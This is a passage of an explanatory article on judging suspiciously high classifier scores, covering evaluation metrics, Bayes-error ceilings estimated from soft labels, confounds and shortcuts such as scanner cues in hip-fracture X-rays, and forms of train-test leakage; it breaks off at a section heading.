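# When a classifier scores too well: telling real signal from leakage, confounding and shortcuts

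## What a classifier's score measures and what can inflate it

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes, such as emails into "spam" and "not spam" or hip X-rays into "fracture" and "no fracture". The class it has to predict for a case is that case's label. A feature is any property of the input that it can use for the prediction, whether a named column such as the patient's age or a pattern of pixels that the classifier finds on its own. A learning algorithm derives the rule that connects features to labels from a training set of cases with known labels. The developers then try the finished classifier on a test set of other labelled cases, which should have played no part in training. The classifier's score summarizes how well it does on the test set.

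A score of 95 to 100% on a task that experts find hard may mean that the classifier has found a pattern the experts missed. It may also mean that it recognises the scanner a hospital uses for its sickest patients, or that the test inputs contained some of the answers. The score alone doesn't distinguish these cases.

### How the common scores work

We can show the arithmetic with ten invented X-rays. The classifier gives each image an output between 0 and 1 and predicts a fracture when the output is above a threshold, here 0.5.

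| Image | Label | Output | Prediction | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | fracture | 0.95 | fracture | true positive |
| 2 | fracture | 0.85 | fracture | true positive |
| 3 | none | 0.75 | fracture | false positive |
| 4 | fracture | 0.65 | fracture | true positive |
| 5 | none | 0.55 | fracture | false positive |
| 6 | none | 0.40 | none | true negative |
| 7 | fracture | 0.35 | none | false negative |
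| 8 | none | 0.20 | none | true negative |
| 9 | none | 0.10 | none | true negative |
| 10 | none | 0.05 | none | true negative |

Accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct, here 7 of 10. Precision is the share of predicted fractures that are real (3 of 5, or 60%). Recall, which doctors call sensitivity, is the share of real fractures that the classifier catches (3 of 4, or 75%). The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, an average that is closer to the lower of the two than to the higher. Here it is 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) = 0.67.

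All four change with the threshold. At 0.3 the classifier would also catch image 7, raising recall to 100%, but it would wrongly flag image 6, lowering precision to 57%. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a single threshold. It is the probability that a random positive case gets a higher output than a random negative one. The table contains 4 × 6 = 24 pairs of a fractured and a healthy hip. The fractured hip has the higher output in 20 of them, so the AUROC is 20/24, or 0.83. Random ranking would give 0.5 on average, and perfect ranking would give 1.0.

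The base rate is the share of cases that belong to the positive class, 40% in the table. Accuracy means little without it. *Evaluating Machine Learning Models and Their Diagnostic Value* (Varoquaux and Colliot, 2023) gives the example of 1,000 samples, 10 of them cancerous. A classifier that always answers "no cancer" is 99% accurate but finds none of the cancers, so its recall is zero. Its AUROC is 0.5 because every case gets the same output. Google advises developers in its introductory machine learning course to avoid accuracy for data this imbalanced.

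A low base rate also lowers precision. Suppose a test catches 99% of sick people and clears 90% of healthy people. If the disease affects one person in 1,000, then among 100,000 people the test flags 99 of the 100 who are sick and 9,990 of the 99,900 who are healthy, so only about 1% of its positives are real. In a study where half the participants are sick, the same test has a precision of 91%. Its AUROC would be the same in both groups, so AUROC is useful for comparing classifiers but a poor guide to how many positives will be false.

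A classifier's score depends somewhat on the arbitrary division of data into training and test sets, so cross-validation averages the scores from several divisions. In the five-fold version, developers cut the data into five parts, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until each part has served once as the test set. If they also want to compare designs or tune settings, they need a separate validation set, because choosing the version that does best on the test set makes the test score too optimistic.

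### From the score to the claim

A score describes how one classifier performed on one set of cases. People usually use it to support a much broader claim, for instance that the classifier detects fractures in real hospitals. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write this relation as M ∧ A → I, meaning that a measurement M supports an inference I only in combination with assumptions A. They take the idea from psychological testing, where inferring a person's intelligence from a test score raises the same problem.

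The smallest step goes from the test set to new cases from the same source. Suppose a function ℓ gives 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. The measured error of a classifier f is the average of ℓ(f(x), y) over the test cases, where x is the input and y the label. The expected error is the average over the whole population from which those cases came. Freiesleben and Zezulka list three conditions that together make the first a good estimate of the second:

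- the test cases are independent of the classifier, so developers can't have trained on them;
- they are independent draws from one fixed population;
- there are enough of them.

Of the things that can inflate a score, chance variation from a small test set is the easiest to quantify. By Varoquaux and Colliot's figures, a classifier with a true accuracy of 95% will typically score from 90 to 99% on 100 test cases, but within about 1.4 percentage points of 95% on 1,000.

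Even when all three conditions hold, they only support a conclusion about more data of the same kind. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, was for years the standard test in computer vision. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that when researchers rebuilt its test set following the original recipe, models did about 11 to 14% worse on the new images, although their ranking held. The researchers attributed the drop to subtle differences between the two rounds of collection. If performance can fall that much on a close copy of the original test set, it could easily fall further on data from a different hospital.

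A claim about real use assumes that performance carries over to other places, people and machines, and that the label stands for the property in question. Psychologists call the second condition construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (2025) defines as whether a test measures the phenomenon it is meant to measure. For example, *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) took its labels from software that scanned radiologists' notes for mentions of a fracture. An X-ray could therefore be labelled "fracture" even if the break showed only on another image of the same patient. A classifier that matched the notes perfectly could still misread some X-rays.

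### Rival explanations of a high score

Ideally, a high score comes from real signal, meaning that the classifier relies on informative features that reflect the property itself. The data limit how informative those features can be.

Chance is usually the easiest alternative explanation for a high score to rule out. A classifier that guesses at random on ten balanced cases gets at least nine right about 1% of the time. A team that tries 100 such classifiers and reports the best one has roughly a two-in-three chance of reporting an accuracy of 90% or more. With 1,000 test cases, reaching 90% by luck is practically impossible.

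Leakage means building or testing a classifier with information it would not have in real use. For example, scans of one patient may be in both the training and the test set, or an input column may record something that happened only after the diagnosis. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) defines leakage more broadly, as any spurious relationship between inputs and label that arises from collecting, sampling or processing the data. That definition includes most artefacts, which are patterns that come from how the data were collected or processed rather than from the thing under study. The narrower definition is useful because it separates faults that need different checks.

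A confound is a variable related to both the inputs and the label, often because of how the data were collected. It can be mistaken for the property of interest. Suppose a hospital X-rays emergency patients on one machine and outpatients on another. Emergency patients have more fractures, and the two machines produce images that look slightly different, so the differences caused by the machines also predict fractures.

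A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the dataset without reflecting the property the classifier is said to detect. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues trained a small neural network to tell stars from moons as a toy example. In the training images, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement. Its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers broke the link between position and shape, because it had learned position. A rule based on shape, or on the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), would have done equally well on the original test, so no test set drawn from the same source as the training data could have shown which of the three rules the network had learned.

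These explanations overlap, and researchers use their names loosely. Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* that many machine learning papers use "confounder" for the shortcut itself. A confound puts a misleading correlation into the data, and a shortcut arises if the classifier then relies on it. Shortcuts can also arise from sound data. Waterbirds spend more time near water than landbirds, so a bird classifier can rely on the background even if the photographs are a representative sample. By contrast, a photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures is an artefact of sampling.

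Unlike a shortcut, leakage invalidates the test itself. A classifier that uses a shortcut can have a score that accurately predicts how it will do on the next thousand patients at the same hospital, though it may do worse at another hospital. A score inflated by leakage overstates performance even at the same hospital, because in actual use the classifier has only the information available at that moment.

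### A fracture detector and its scanners

The hip study shows how completely a confound can account for a score. Badgeley and colleagues collected 23,602 hip X-rays from the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York. Only about 3% showed a fracture, so a classifier that never predicted one would have been about 97% accurate. The team kept all images of a patient on the same side of the split, which prevented one common form of leakage. From the image alone, their classifier predicted fractures with an AUROC of 0.78 and the scanner model with an AUROC of 1.00.

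To see where the 0.78 came from, they built new test sets that paired the fracture images with an about equal number of fracture-free ones. When they picked the fracture-free images at random, the AUROC was 0.77, even though the base rate rose from 3% to 50%. Matching patients on age and sex gave 0.76. Also matching on body mass index, pain and recent falls lowered it to 0.67. When they added hospital variables, such as the scanner, the department and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority, the AUROC fell to 0.52 (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58), which is no better than chance.

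The model had been using the circumstances of the patient and the scan to predict fractures. This result reflects how the model was built more than what X-rays can show, because the team had shrunk each image to 299 × 299 pixels and had only 572 fracture images for training. The shrinking may have erased fine cracks, but it left traces of the scanner that the model could still detect.

### Which features are legitimate depends on the claim

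Whether a feature is spurious depends on the task. The scanner's imprint is useless as evidence of disease, but it is a good feature for a classifier meant to identify which hospital took an image. Steinmann and colleagues make the same point with their bird example. If the task were to sort the pictures by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird's plumage would be spurious.

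Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, examined how researchers decide which correlations are spurious. Only 12 of the 287 papers they reviewed relied on a causal definition. In far more, the objection was that a correlation would not generalise to new data (44%) or was irrelevant to the task (36%). In others, it was that the correlation was harmful or that a human wouldn't use it. Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness is rarely a property of the data and mostly reflects what the developer or user wants. This seems right as a description of the field, but it makes spuriousness sound more subjective than it has to be. Once someone has stated precisely what the classifier is supposed to detect, and where, whether a given feature is suitable is largely a factual question.

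Even within one hospital, whether a model should use a given cue can depend on who uses its output. Badgeley and colleagues argue that a fully autonomous system can use the patient's age or the priority of the order, because it only has to predict well. But a radiologist who already knows those facts, and doesn't know that the model used them too, will count the same evidence twice. The team simulated this by combining the image model's output with the patient data as though the two were independent, and got an AUROC of 0.84. A single model given both from the start reached 0.86, so not knowing what the score already contained caused a small loss in performance.

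### Two opposite errors

Someone who sees a surprising score can mistake an artefact for a discovery or dismiss a real finding as an artefact. The second error is easy to make after the Mount Sinai result, where matching lowered the AUROC from 0.78 to 0.52. An earlier hip fracture detector, by Gale and colleagues in Australia, had a reported AUROC of 0.99, and Badgeley and colleagues found the same value both before and after matching. They had fewer variables to match on, so a confound outside their list remains possible. Still, there are plausible reasons for the difference. Gale's team had about twice as many training images and a higher share of fractures. They also used a separate network to crop each image to the hip joint at high resolution, which removes the edges, where hospital-specific marks tend to sit.

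Dismissing a feature because no human can see it is also risky. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) discusses experiments with adversarial images, which are pictures altered, often too slightly for people to notice, in ways that make a network misclassify them. Networks trained only on such images classified ordinary photographs well, so the invisible patterns must carry real information about the label. Buckner does not conclude that the patterns are real properties of the objects. A lens flare, the streak of light that a camera adds to a picture, can also be useful for prediction, though it is not a property of the object. Cross-validation will confirm that either kind of pattern predicts the label, but it cannot show which kind the classifier has found.

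## How high a score the data allow

Every classification task has a highest score that any classifier could reach, because the inputs may not contain enough information to determine every label. If a reported score is well above the estimate of that limit, either the score or the estimate is wrong, and a reader can often see this before finding any particular fault.

### The Bayes error

Suppose 100 patients have identical X-rays and 70 of them have a fracture. A classifier that sees only the X-ray has to give all 100 the same answer. The best answer is "fracture", which is wrong for 30 of them. In general, if p is the probability that a case with a given input is positive, the best classifier picks the more likely class and is wrong with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller. The average of this probability over all cases is the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any classifier could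 reach with the given inputs and labels.

If the inputs determine the label for 80% of cases and leave odds of 70 to 30 for the other 20%, the Bayes error is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, so the highest expected accuracy is 94%. The best possible classifier could beat 94% on a particular test set by luck, but not by much. On 1,000 random cases it would get 940 right on average, with a standard deviation of about 7.5, so a score of 99% would be more than six standard deviations too high.

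The ceiling on a classifier's score applies only to one combination of inputs and labels. Adding the patient's age or a sharper image to the inputs can raise it, and changing who assigns the labels can raise or lower it.

### Estimating the ceiling from soft labels

The difficulty is that nobody knows p for real cases. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, estimate the Bayes error from soft labels, which give a probability such as 0.7 where an ordinary hard label gives only "fracture" or "none". With soft labels c₁ to cₙ for n cases, their estimate is

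β̂ = (1/n) Σ min(cᵢ, 1 − cᵢ).

The calculation needs neither the inputs nor a trained model, so a hospital could do it from its doctors' recorded confidence without releasing any scans. If the soft labels are exact, the estimate from n cases is correct on average, and with probability at least 1 − δ it is within √(ln(2/δ) / 8n) of the true Bayes error. At 95% confidence, this margin is 2.1 percentage points for 1,000 cases and 0.7 for 10,000.

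Exact soft labels rarely exist. Usually, several people label each case and their vote shares are used instead, which makes the estimated error too low. If a case has p = 0.7 and three annotators vote independently, they are unanimous 37% of the time, and the case then looks certain and adds nothing to the estimate. Otherwise they split two to one and the case adds 1/3. On average it adds 0.21 instead of 0.30. In the example above, three annotators per case would turn a true ceiling of 94% into an estimated 95.8%.

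More annotators shrink this bias. Ishida and colleagues proved an upper bound on it, but a very loose one. For 10,000 images with about 50 annotators each, the bound is 0.557, although the Bayes error of a two-class task can never exceed 0.5. *Practical Estimation of the Optimal Classification Error with Soft Labels and Calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proves a bound of 0.00276 for the same data. The newer bound is tighter because it reflects the fact that the bias is large only for cases near p = 0.5 and nearly vanishes for clear-cut ones.

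Most datasets have far fewer than 50 annotators per case. Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, studied GoEmotions, a set of Reddit comments labelled by emotion, with an average of 3.4 annotators per comment. With seven emotion classes, the estimated error floor ranged from 26% to 39% depending on the statistical method. The floor was 38% of a standard classifier's actual error by some methods, which would leave plenty of room for improvement, and 103% by others, which would mean the classifier had already made fewer errors than the floor allows. Inoshita treats a result past the limit as a warning with three possible causes: the accuracy ceiling is set too low, the test annotations have leaked, or the ceiling and the score use different ways of choosing the correct label.

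### When the annotators saw something else

Ishida and colleagues saw such a warning sign in their own experiments with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They grouped the classes into two, for instance things found on land and things found on water or in the sky. In all four groupings they tried, a Vision Transformer (a type of image-recognition network) had a lower error than the estimated Bayes error, which should be impossible.

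They first suspected that the network had overfitted to the test set, which contains near-copies of training images. Its error rose slightly on a version without the duplicates and much more on a newly collected test set, but stayed below the supposed floor. They eventually attributed the result to a mismatch between the two sets of labels. The original labels came from the search terms used to find the full-size photographs, while the annotators who supplied the soft labels saw only versions shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels, so they were less certain. When the researchers scored the network against labels drawn at random from the annotators' votes, its error was at or slightly above the floor.

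Ushio and colleagues tried to correct for this kind of distortion, and they show that calibrating the soft labels is not enough. Calibration adjusts the labels until, for example, 70% of the cases marked 0.7 are positive. Suppose the two classes are equally common and perfectly separable, so that the Bayes error is zero. Giving every case a soft label of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, since half the cases are positive, but the estimated Bayes error is then 50%.

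The method they recommend, isotonic calibration, sorts the cases by soft label and then fits the non-decreasing sequence of probabilities closest to the hard labels. They prove that the resulting estimate approaches the true Bayes error as the number of cases grows, if the soft labels rank the cases correctly. Annotators may be consistently underconfident or overconfident, but they must not rank a less likely case above a more likely one. On CIFAR-10, the calibrated estimates were far more plausible than the raw ones. The ordering assumption is still strong, because shrinking a photograph may make some objects much harder to recognise than others.

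### Ceilings for balanced error and AUROC

A ceiling on accuracy is of little use for rare classes. If a disease affects 1% of people and the inputs say nothing about who has it, the ceiling is still 99%. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026), in *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC*, extended the soft-label method to AUROC and to the balanced error rate, which is the average of the error rates among positive and among negative cases. If θ is the base rate, the lowest possible balanced error is the average of

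½ min(p/θ, (1 − p)/(1 − θ)).

For AUROC, take two random cases with probabilities p and p′. The best ranking puts the likelier positive first, and the chance that the pair's true labels are the other way round is min(p(1 − p′), p′(1 − p)). The highest possible AUROC is

1 − (average of that minimum over all pairs) / (2θ(1 − θ)).

For the uninformative disease data, the formulas give a balanced error of 50% and an AUROC of 0.5, as they should. In the example where the accuracy ceiling is 94%, the best possible AUROC is 0.988 if both the certain and the uncertain cases divide evenly between the classes. An AUROC of 0.98 is then possible, even though an accuracy of 98% is not.

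The AUROC ceiling is also harder to estimate when one class is rare. Ushio and colleagues prove a bound on the estimate's error. With exact soft labels for 10,000 cases and a known base rate, that bound is about 0.04 at a base rate of 50% and about 0.19 at 1%. These are worst-case figures, and typical errors should be smaller.

Nobody knows the true ceiling for real data, so it is hard to tell a good estimator of it from a bad one. The 2026 work adapts an earlier test that replaces a known share of the labels with random ones. This shifts the best possible score by an amount the researchers can calculate, and they penalise an estimator whose estimates do not shift to match.

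### Benchmarks with a built-in ceiling

Benchmark developers can also set the ceiling themselves. Language models learn from text from across the internet, which may include a benchmark's questions and answers, a problem known as contamination. Ushio and colleagues mention that knowing the best possible performance can help detect contamination, and Ishida and co-workers have proposed a way to know that limit in advance. Developers write questions with several equally correct answers and pick one at random as the official answer. Even a model that can identify every correct answer can match the official one only by chance.

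Suppose half of 1,000 questions have two correct answers, and the developers pick one of the two at random for the answer key. The ceiling is then 75%, and a perfect model without access to the key would score 78% or more less than 1% of the time. A model that scores 90% must have had some access to the key. Because the developers set the probabilities, this method avoids the problems of estimating p from human votes. But a weak model that has memorised a fifth of the answers may score well below 75%, so a score under the ceiling does not rule out contamination.

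### Disagreement among annotators is not always a ceiling

Without soft labels, researchers often use how often two annotators agree as a rough ceiling on a classifier's score. *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) made this its main hypothesis after comparing annotators and classifiers on tweets in 13 languages. The idea seems natural because a program that learns from people is unlikely to agree with them more than they agree with each other.

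A model can agree with annotators more often than they agree with each other. On a case with p = 0.7, two independent annotators agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while a model that always picks the likelier label agrees with each of them 70% of the time. In the running example, the annotators would agree on 91.6% of cases, below the true ceiling of 94%. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, confirmed this in simulations. They trained a simple model on 1,000 cases labelled by two noisy annotators and tested it on 100 more. Averaged over 100 runs, the model's F1 against the annotators was 0.67, while the annotators' F1 against each other was 0.58. The model did worse than the annotators only when it had too little of the information they used. Richie and colleagues also cite an earlier survey by Boguslav and Cohen,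 which found 20 real systems that beat annotator agreement, including one for detecting deception.

Agreement among human raters is even less relevant when the labels come from another source. If a biopsy determines whether a tumour is malignant, disagreement among radiologists reflects how well they read scans, and a classifier may detect information in the scan that they miss.

A model can also exceed the usual level of agreement by learning the habits of the particular people who labelled its data. This may have happened with electroencephalograms (EEGs), recordings of the brain's electrical activity. For years, classifiers were about 85 to 90% accurate on the standard public collection for telling normal from abnormal EEGs, which has 2,993 recordings. Gemein and colleagues, in *Machine-Learning-Based Diagnostics of EEG Pathology* (2020), suggested that classifiers were nearing the limit,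 because neurologists agree with each other only 86 to 88% of the time. *Scope and Arbitration in Machine Learning Clinical EEG Classification* (2023) cites a later study that put agreement at 82 to 86%.

Then Zhu, Kandasamy and colleagues (2024), in *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification*, reported 99.0%. Their system cuts each recording into one-minute windows, scores each one for signs of abnormality, and uses a second model to turn the scores into a verdict. They argue that the supposed ceiling did not apply to this collection, because a single panel had labelled it by consensus and a model can learn one panel's judgement. The collection's description reports 97 to 100% agreement among raters. On a larger set with labels taken from ordinary clinical reports, the same approach reached only about 87%, as expected if the panel's consistency explained the difference.

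The argument removes the objection that 99% is impossible, but it does not establish that the result is correct. Adding the second model to the best of the four window-scoring models raised accuracy from 85.3 to 99.0%. The other three also reached at least 97.7% this way, including one that did much worse in most other set-ups. One figure caption gives the number of scored recordings as 2,993, the size of the whole collection, but the test set has only 276. The caption may be a mistake, because elsewhere the paper describes two or three errors on the test set, which fits 99.0%. But if the second model had been trained on the recordings it was scored on, such a high score would not be surprising. Other researchers were still describing a plateau near 87% in 2024. The 99% is best treated as unconfirmed until an independent group reproduces it.

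*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) proves that a model's true accuracy is at least as high as its agreement with the combined human labels, provided that, where those labels are wrong, the model is more likely to give the right answer than to repeat the mistake. A model that has learned one panel's labeling habits could easily fail this condition.

### How much luck can explain

Suppose a classifier gets 49 of 50 test cases right. The exact binomial 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy is 89.4% to 99.9%. This rules out pure guessing, but the true accuracy may well be 92%.

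Trying many versions of a classifier increases the effect of luck on the best score. If 100 classifiers flip coins on 50 balanced cases, the best of them will get about 68% right on average. A team would need to try around a trillion coin-flippers to have a reasonable chance of one scoring 96% on 50 cases. Much less luck is needed for a good classifier to look nearly perfect. One with a true accuracy of 90% has about a 3% chance of getting at least 49 of 50 right, and if a team tests 20 independent versions that accurate, there is about a 50% chance that at least one will do so. Choosing among versions by their test scores is a form of leakage, which a later section covers.

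*Systematic misestimation of machine learning performance in neuroimaging studies of depression* measured how test-set size affects accuracy estimates on real data. A classifier that used brain scans to distinguish depressed patients from healthy people was 61% accurate on the full set of 268 people. On random test sets of 20 people, its accuracy ranged from 35% to 95%, and was at least 70% in 30% of the sets. With 100 people, the range narrowed to between 51% and 79%.

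If researchers are more likely to publish high scores, small studies will look better than large ones. *Using Machine Learning and Structural Neuroimaging to Detect First Episode Psychosis* found that accuracy in earlier brain-scan studies fell as sample size rose, with a correlation of −0.41 for established schizophrenia and −0.59 for first episodes of psychosis (leaving out one outlier). Most studies up to 2015 reported accuracies of 70 to 100%, while results from 2016 on ranged from chance level to 85%.

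### Weighing a real result against a flaw

Earlier scores on the same question help in judging how plausible a new one is. According to *Multimodal Machine Learning Approaches to Detect Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder (ADHD)*, small psychiatric imaging studies have reported accuracies as high as 95%, while large ones on the same question get 60 to 65%. The review also found that many ADHD studies chose their features using the full dataset, including the test cases. So if a new psychiatric classifier scores 99%, a flaw in the study is a more likely explanation than a real signal that strong.

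Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability given new evidence, makes the comparison explicit. The numbers below are invented, and the test set is large enough that chance can be ignored.

| Explanation | Probability before seeing the score | Chance of scoring 99% if true | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real signal this strong, no serious flaw | 1% | 90% | 0.009 |
| Serious flaw | 20% | 10% | 0.020 |
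| Neither | 79% | about 0 | about 0 |

The probability that the result is real is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.020), or 31%. The score raised this probability from 1%, but a flaw is still about twice as likely. For an easy task such as telling cats from dogs, the prior probability of a real 99% result might be 70%. With the same assumptions about flaws, the probability that the same score is real would be about 97%.

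An estimated ceiling changes the first row. If soft labels put the ceiling at 94% and we are 90% sure of that estimate, the prior for a real 99% result drops from 1% to 0.1%, and the final probability drops from 31% to about 4%. Passing further tests can raise the probability. For example, passing a check that 90% of real results but only 10% of flawed ones would pass raises the original 31% to about 80%.

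## Leakage between training and test data

The 20% chance of a serious flaw in that calculation was invented, but for many fields it would not be too high. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023), the journal version of the survey mentioned earlier, collected 22 reviews from 17 fields in which specialists had looked for errors in their own field's machine learning papers. All 22 reported leakage, affecting 294 papers in total. By May 2024, Kapoor and Narayanan's online list had grown to 41 reviews from 30 fields, with 648 affected papers.

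These counts don't give an overall rate. Of the 648 papers, 156 came from a single review of legal research that examined 171, while a medical review found problems in only 3 of the 15 it examined. The total is probably too low, because most reviewers read the papers without checking the code.

Kapoor and Narayanan sort leakage into eight types, in three groups:

| Group | Type | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
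| Training and test data not cleanly separated | No test set | Scoring a classifier on its own training cases |
| | Pre-processing on all the data | Adding artificial rare cases before the split |
| | Feature selection on all the data | Picking the features that best predict the label, test cases included |
| | Duplicates | The same case in both sets |
| Illegitimate features | (not subdivided) | Using blood pressure drugs to predict high blood pressure |
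| Test set not drawn from the population of interest | Temporal leakage | Test cases older than the training cases |
| | Non-independence | Tissue images from one patient in both sets |
| | Sampling bias | Leaving out borderline cases of autism |

The next section covers features that reveal the label. In the other common faults, the classifier or the people building it get information about the test cases.

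### Duplicates

If a test case also appears in the training set, a classifier can remember the label. Suppose a share q of the test cases have a copy in the training set, and the classifier's accuracy on the rest is a. If it remembers every copy, its score is

q + (1 − q)a.

Suppose a classifier has a true accuracy of 80% and gets every test case that also appears in the training data right. If 30% of the test cases are duplicated this way, it scores 86%. To score 95%, it would need 75% of them duplicated, so a few duplicates can't explain a nearly perfect score on a hard task.

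The quickest check is to score the classifier on only the test cases that have no match in the training set. However, those cases may be harder for other reasons, since typical items tend to get copied more often. A cleaner check is to delete the matching cases from the training set, retrain the classifier, and score it on the same test set. Sometimes removing duplicates changes the score little, as with CIFAR-10.

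Exact duplicates are easy to find after removing differences such as capital letters and extra spaces. Near duplicates need a measure of similarity. For text, this can be the share of short word sequences that two documents have in common. For images, it can be the difference between small greyscale thumbnails, and for tables of numbers, the distance from each test row to the closest training row. A cluster of distances near zero suggests copies, and someone should then check the closest pairs by hand. News stories need particular care because outlets reprint each other's articles, and a search for matching strings will miss a paraphrase. The fake-news corpus audited later contains duplicates.

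### Several records from one source

Two scans of one patient share that patient's anatomy and usually the same label, even though they are not duplicates. If one scan is in the training set and the other in the test set, a classifier can score well by recognising the patient. The same goes for sentences from one author or short segments of one sound recording. *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* (2026) lists unusually high accuracy, overly smooth learning curves and no confusion between classes as typical symptoms of leakage. An easy task can produce all of these too, so they are only a reason to check for it.

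The remedy is a grouped split, which keeps all cases from one source together in either the training set or the test set. Rerunning the evaluation this way also shows how much the original score depended on recognising sources.

Shulman (2026), in *How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?*, worked out how large the effect of leakage can be in identifying drones from their radio signals, where reported accuracies are often above 95%. The public datasets consist of a few long recordings cut into many short segments, so a random split puts segments of the same recording in both the training and test sets.

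Shulman first simulated the problem. Each segment has 20 features and follows the formula

x = m + v + e,

where m is the average for the segment's class, v is an offset shared by all segments of one recording, and e is fresh noise with a standard deviation of 1. The class averages differ on only one feature. The recording's offset affects only the other 19 and is unrelated to the class, so it is useless for classifying a new recording. Shulman set the distance between the classes so that the best possible accuracy on new recordings was about 65%.

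With eight recordings per class and 50 segments per recording, a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) had these balanced accuracies, averaged over ten simulated datasets:

| Standard deviation of the recording offsets | Random split | Grouped split |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.995 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

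When the offsets are large, the segments form tight clusters, one per recording. A rule that puts each cluster on the correct side of a boundary then classifies almost every segment correctly. Whether a linear rule can do this is a classical question. For N points in general position in p dimensions, with fixed labels, Cover's theorem gives the probability that a flat boundary through the origin separates the two classes:

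C(N, p) = 2^(1−N) × Σ (N−1 choose k), summed over k from 0 to p − 1.

If the number of recordings, N, is no larger than the number of offset features, p, the probability that a linear rule can memorise every recording's class is 1. The simulation has 16 recordings and 19 offset features, so the score on a random split approaches 100%, however hard the real task is. That is 35 percentage points above the best possible accuracy of 65%.

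The measured gap was larger, about 50 points, because the grouped score fell to chance (50%). The random forest had too few recordings to distinguish the one useful feature from the 19 distracting ones. The grouped score therefore shows that this classifier learned nothing that generalizes, but better methods or more recordings might still reveal a signal.

Shulman recommends treating an identification claim as unsupported if two equal classes together have no more recordings than roughly the number of features. This rule is too lenient. By Cover's formula, a flat boundary can still separate the classes 86% of the time with 32 recordings in the simulation, and a random forest is not limited to flat boundaries. With 64 recordings, when a flat boundary would almost never separate the classes, the forest still scored 0.97 on a random split but 0.54 on a grouped one.

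On real data, Shulman tested whether a random forest could tell two drone models apart in DroneRF, a public collection with four independent recordings of each. The macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, was 0.74 with a random split but 0.46, about chance, when each recording in turn served as the test set. A separate comparison of grouping methods gave 0.52. That is outside Shulman's 95% confidence interval for the 0.46 score, 0.44 to 0.47, probably because the interval treats segments as independent when there are only eight recordings.

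The AUROC for detecting whether any drone was present fell only slightly, from 0.985 on the random split to 0.978 on the stricter one. These scores can't show whether the detector would work against a new background, because DroneRF has only one recording without a drone, and segments of that recording had to be in both the training and test data of every split.

The right way to group cases before splitting them depends on what the classifier is claimed to do. A classifier for new patients needs a split by patient, and one for new hospitals needs a split by hospital. If a classifier will predict future events, all the test cases should be later than the training cases. Records made at the same time also belong in the same group. In DroneRF, two receivers captured the lower and upper halves of the radio band during the same flight, so Shulman treated both files as one recording. Sometimes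 nobody knows which cases are related. Kapoor and Narayanan give the example of proteins, where members of one family can resemble each other enough to inflate a score. Some datasets come already cut into segments with no record of their source, which makes a grouped split impossible.

### Choosing features before the split

A team with thousands of features often keeps only those most strongly related to the label. If it chooses them using all the cases before running cross-validation, the labels of the test cases will have influenced the classifier.

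Muandet and Vreeken, in *Generalization*, a university lecture, present the standard demonstration from the textbook by Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman. There are 50 cases in two equal classes, and 5,000 features of pure random noise. Every classifier has a true error of 50%. The faulty procedure is:

1. Use all 50 cases to find the 100 features most strongly correlated with the label.
2. Keep only those features and run cross-validation with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each case the label of the most similar training case.

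Averaged over 50 simulations, the estimated error is 3%.

With 50 cases, the correlation between a noise feature and the label has a standard deviation of about 0.14. By luck, about 100 of the 5,000 noise features will have a correlation stronger than 0.33 in either direction. Each of these separates the averages of the two classes by around 0.8 standard deviations. If the features are independent, 100 of them together put the classes about √100 × 0.8 = 8 standard deviations apart.

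Cross-validation does not reveal the problem because the chance pattern is also present in the held-out cases. In the textbook's simulation, the selected features had an average correlation of 0.28 with the label on ten cases picked at random from the 50, but the average would be zero on new cases.

The correct procedure repeats the selection inside every fold, using only that fold's training cases. The estimated error then averages about 50%. Shuffling the labels and rerunning the entire procedure also exposes the fault, as a later section explains.

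Real projects can look much like this example. *A Case Study* describes a researcher with 75 samples from each of two classes and about 10,000 features, who wanted an accuracy of at least 80%. After a broad search, the best cross-validated accuracy was just under 60%. Anyone in that position will be tempted to select features before cross-validating, and doing so on all 150 samples could produce the desired score even if the features carried no real signal.

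### Normalising and filling gaps

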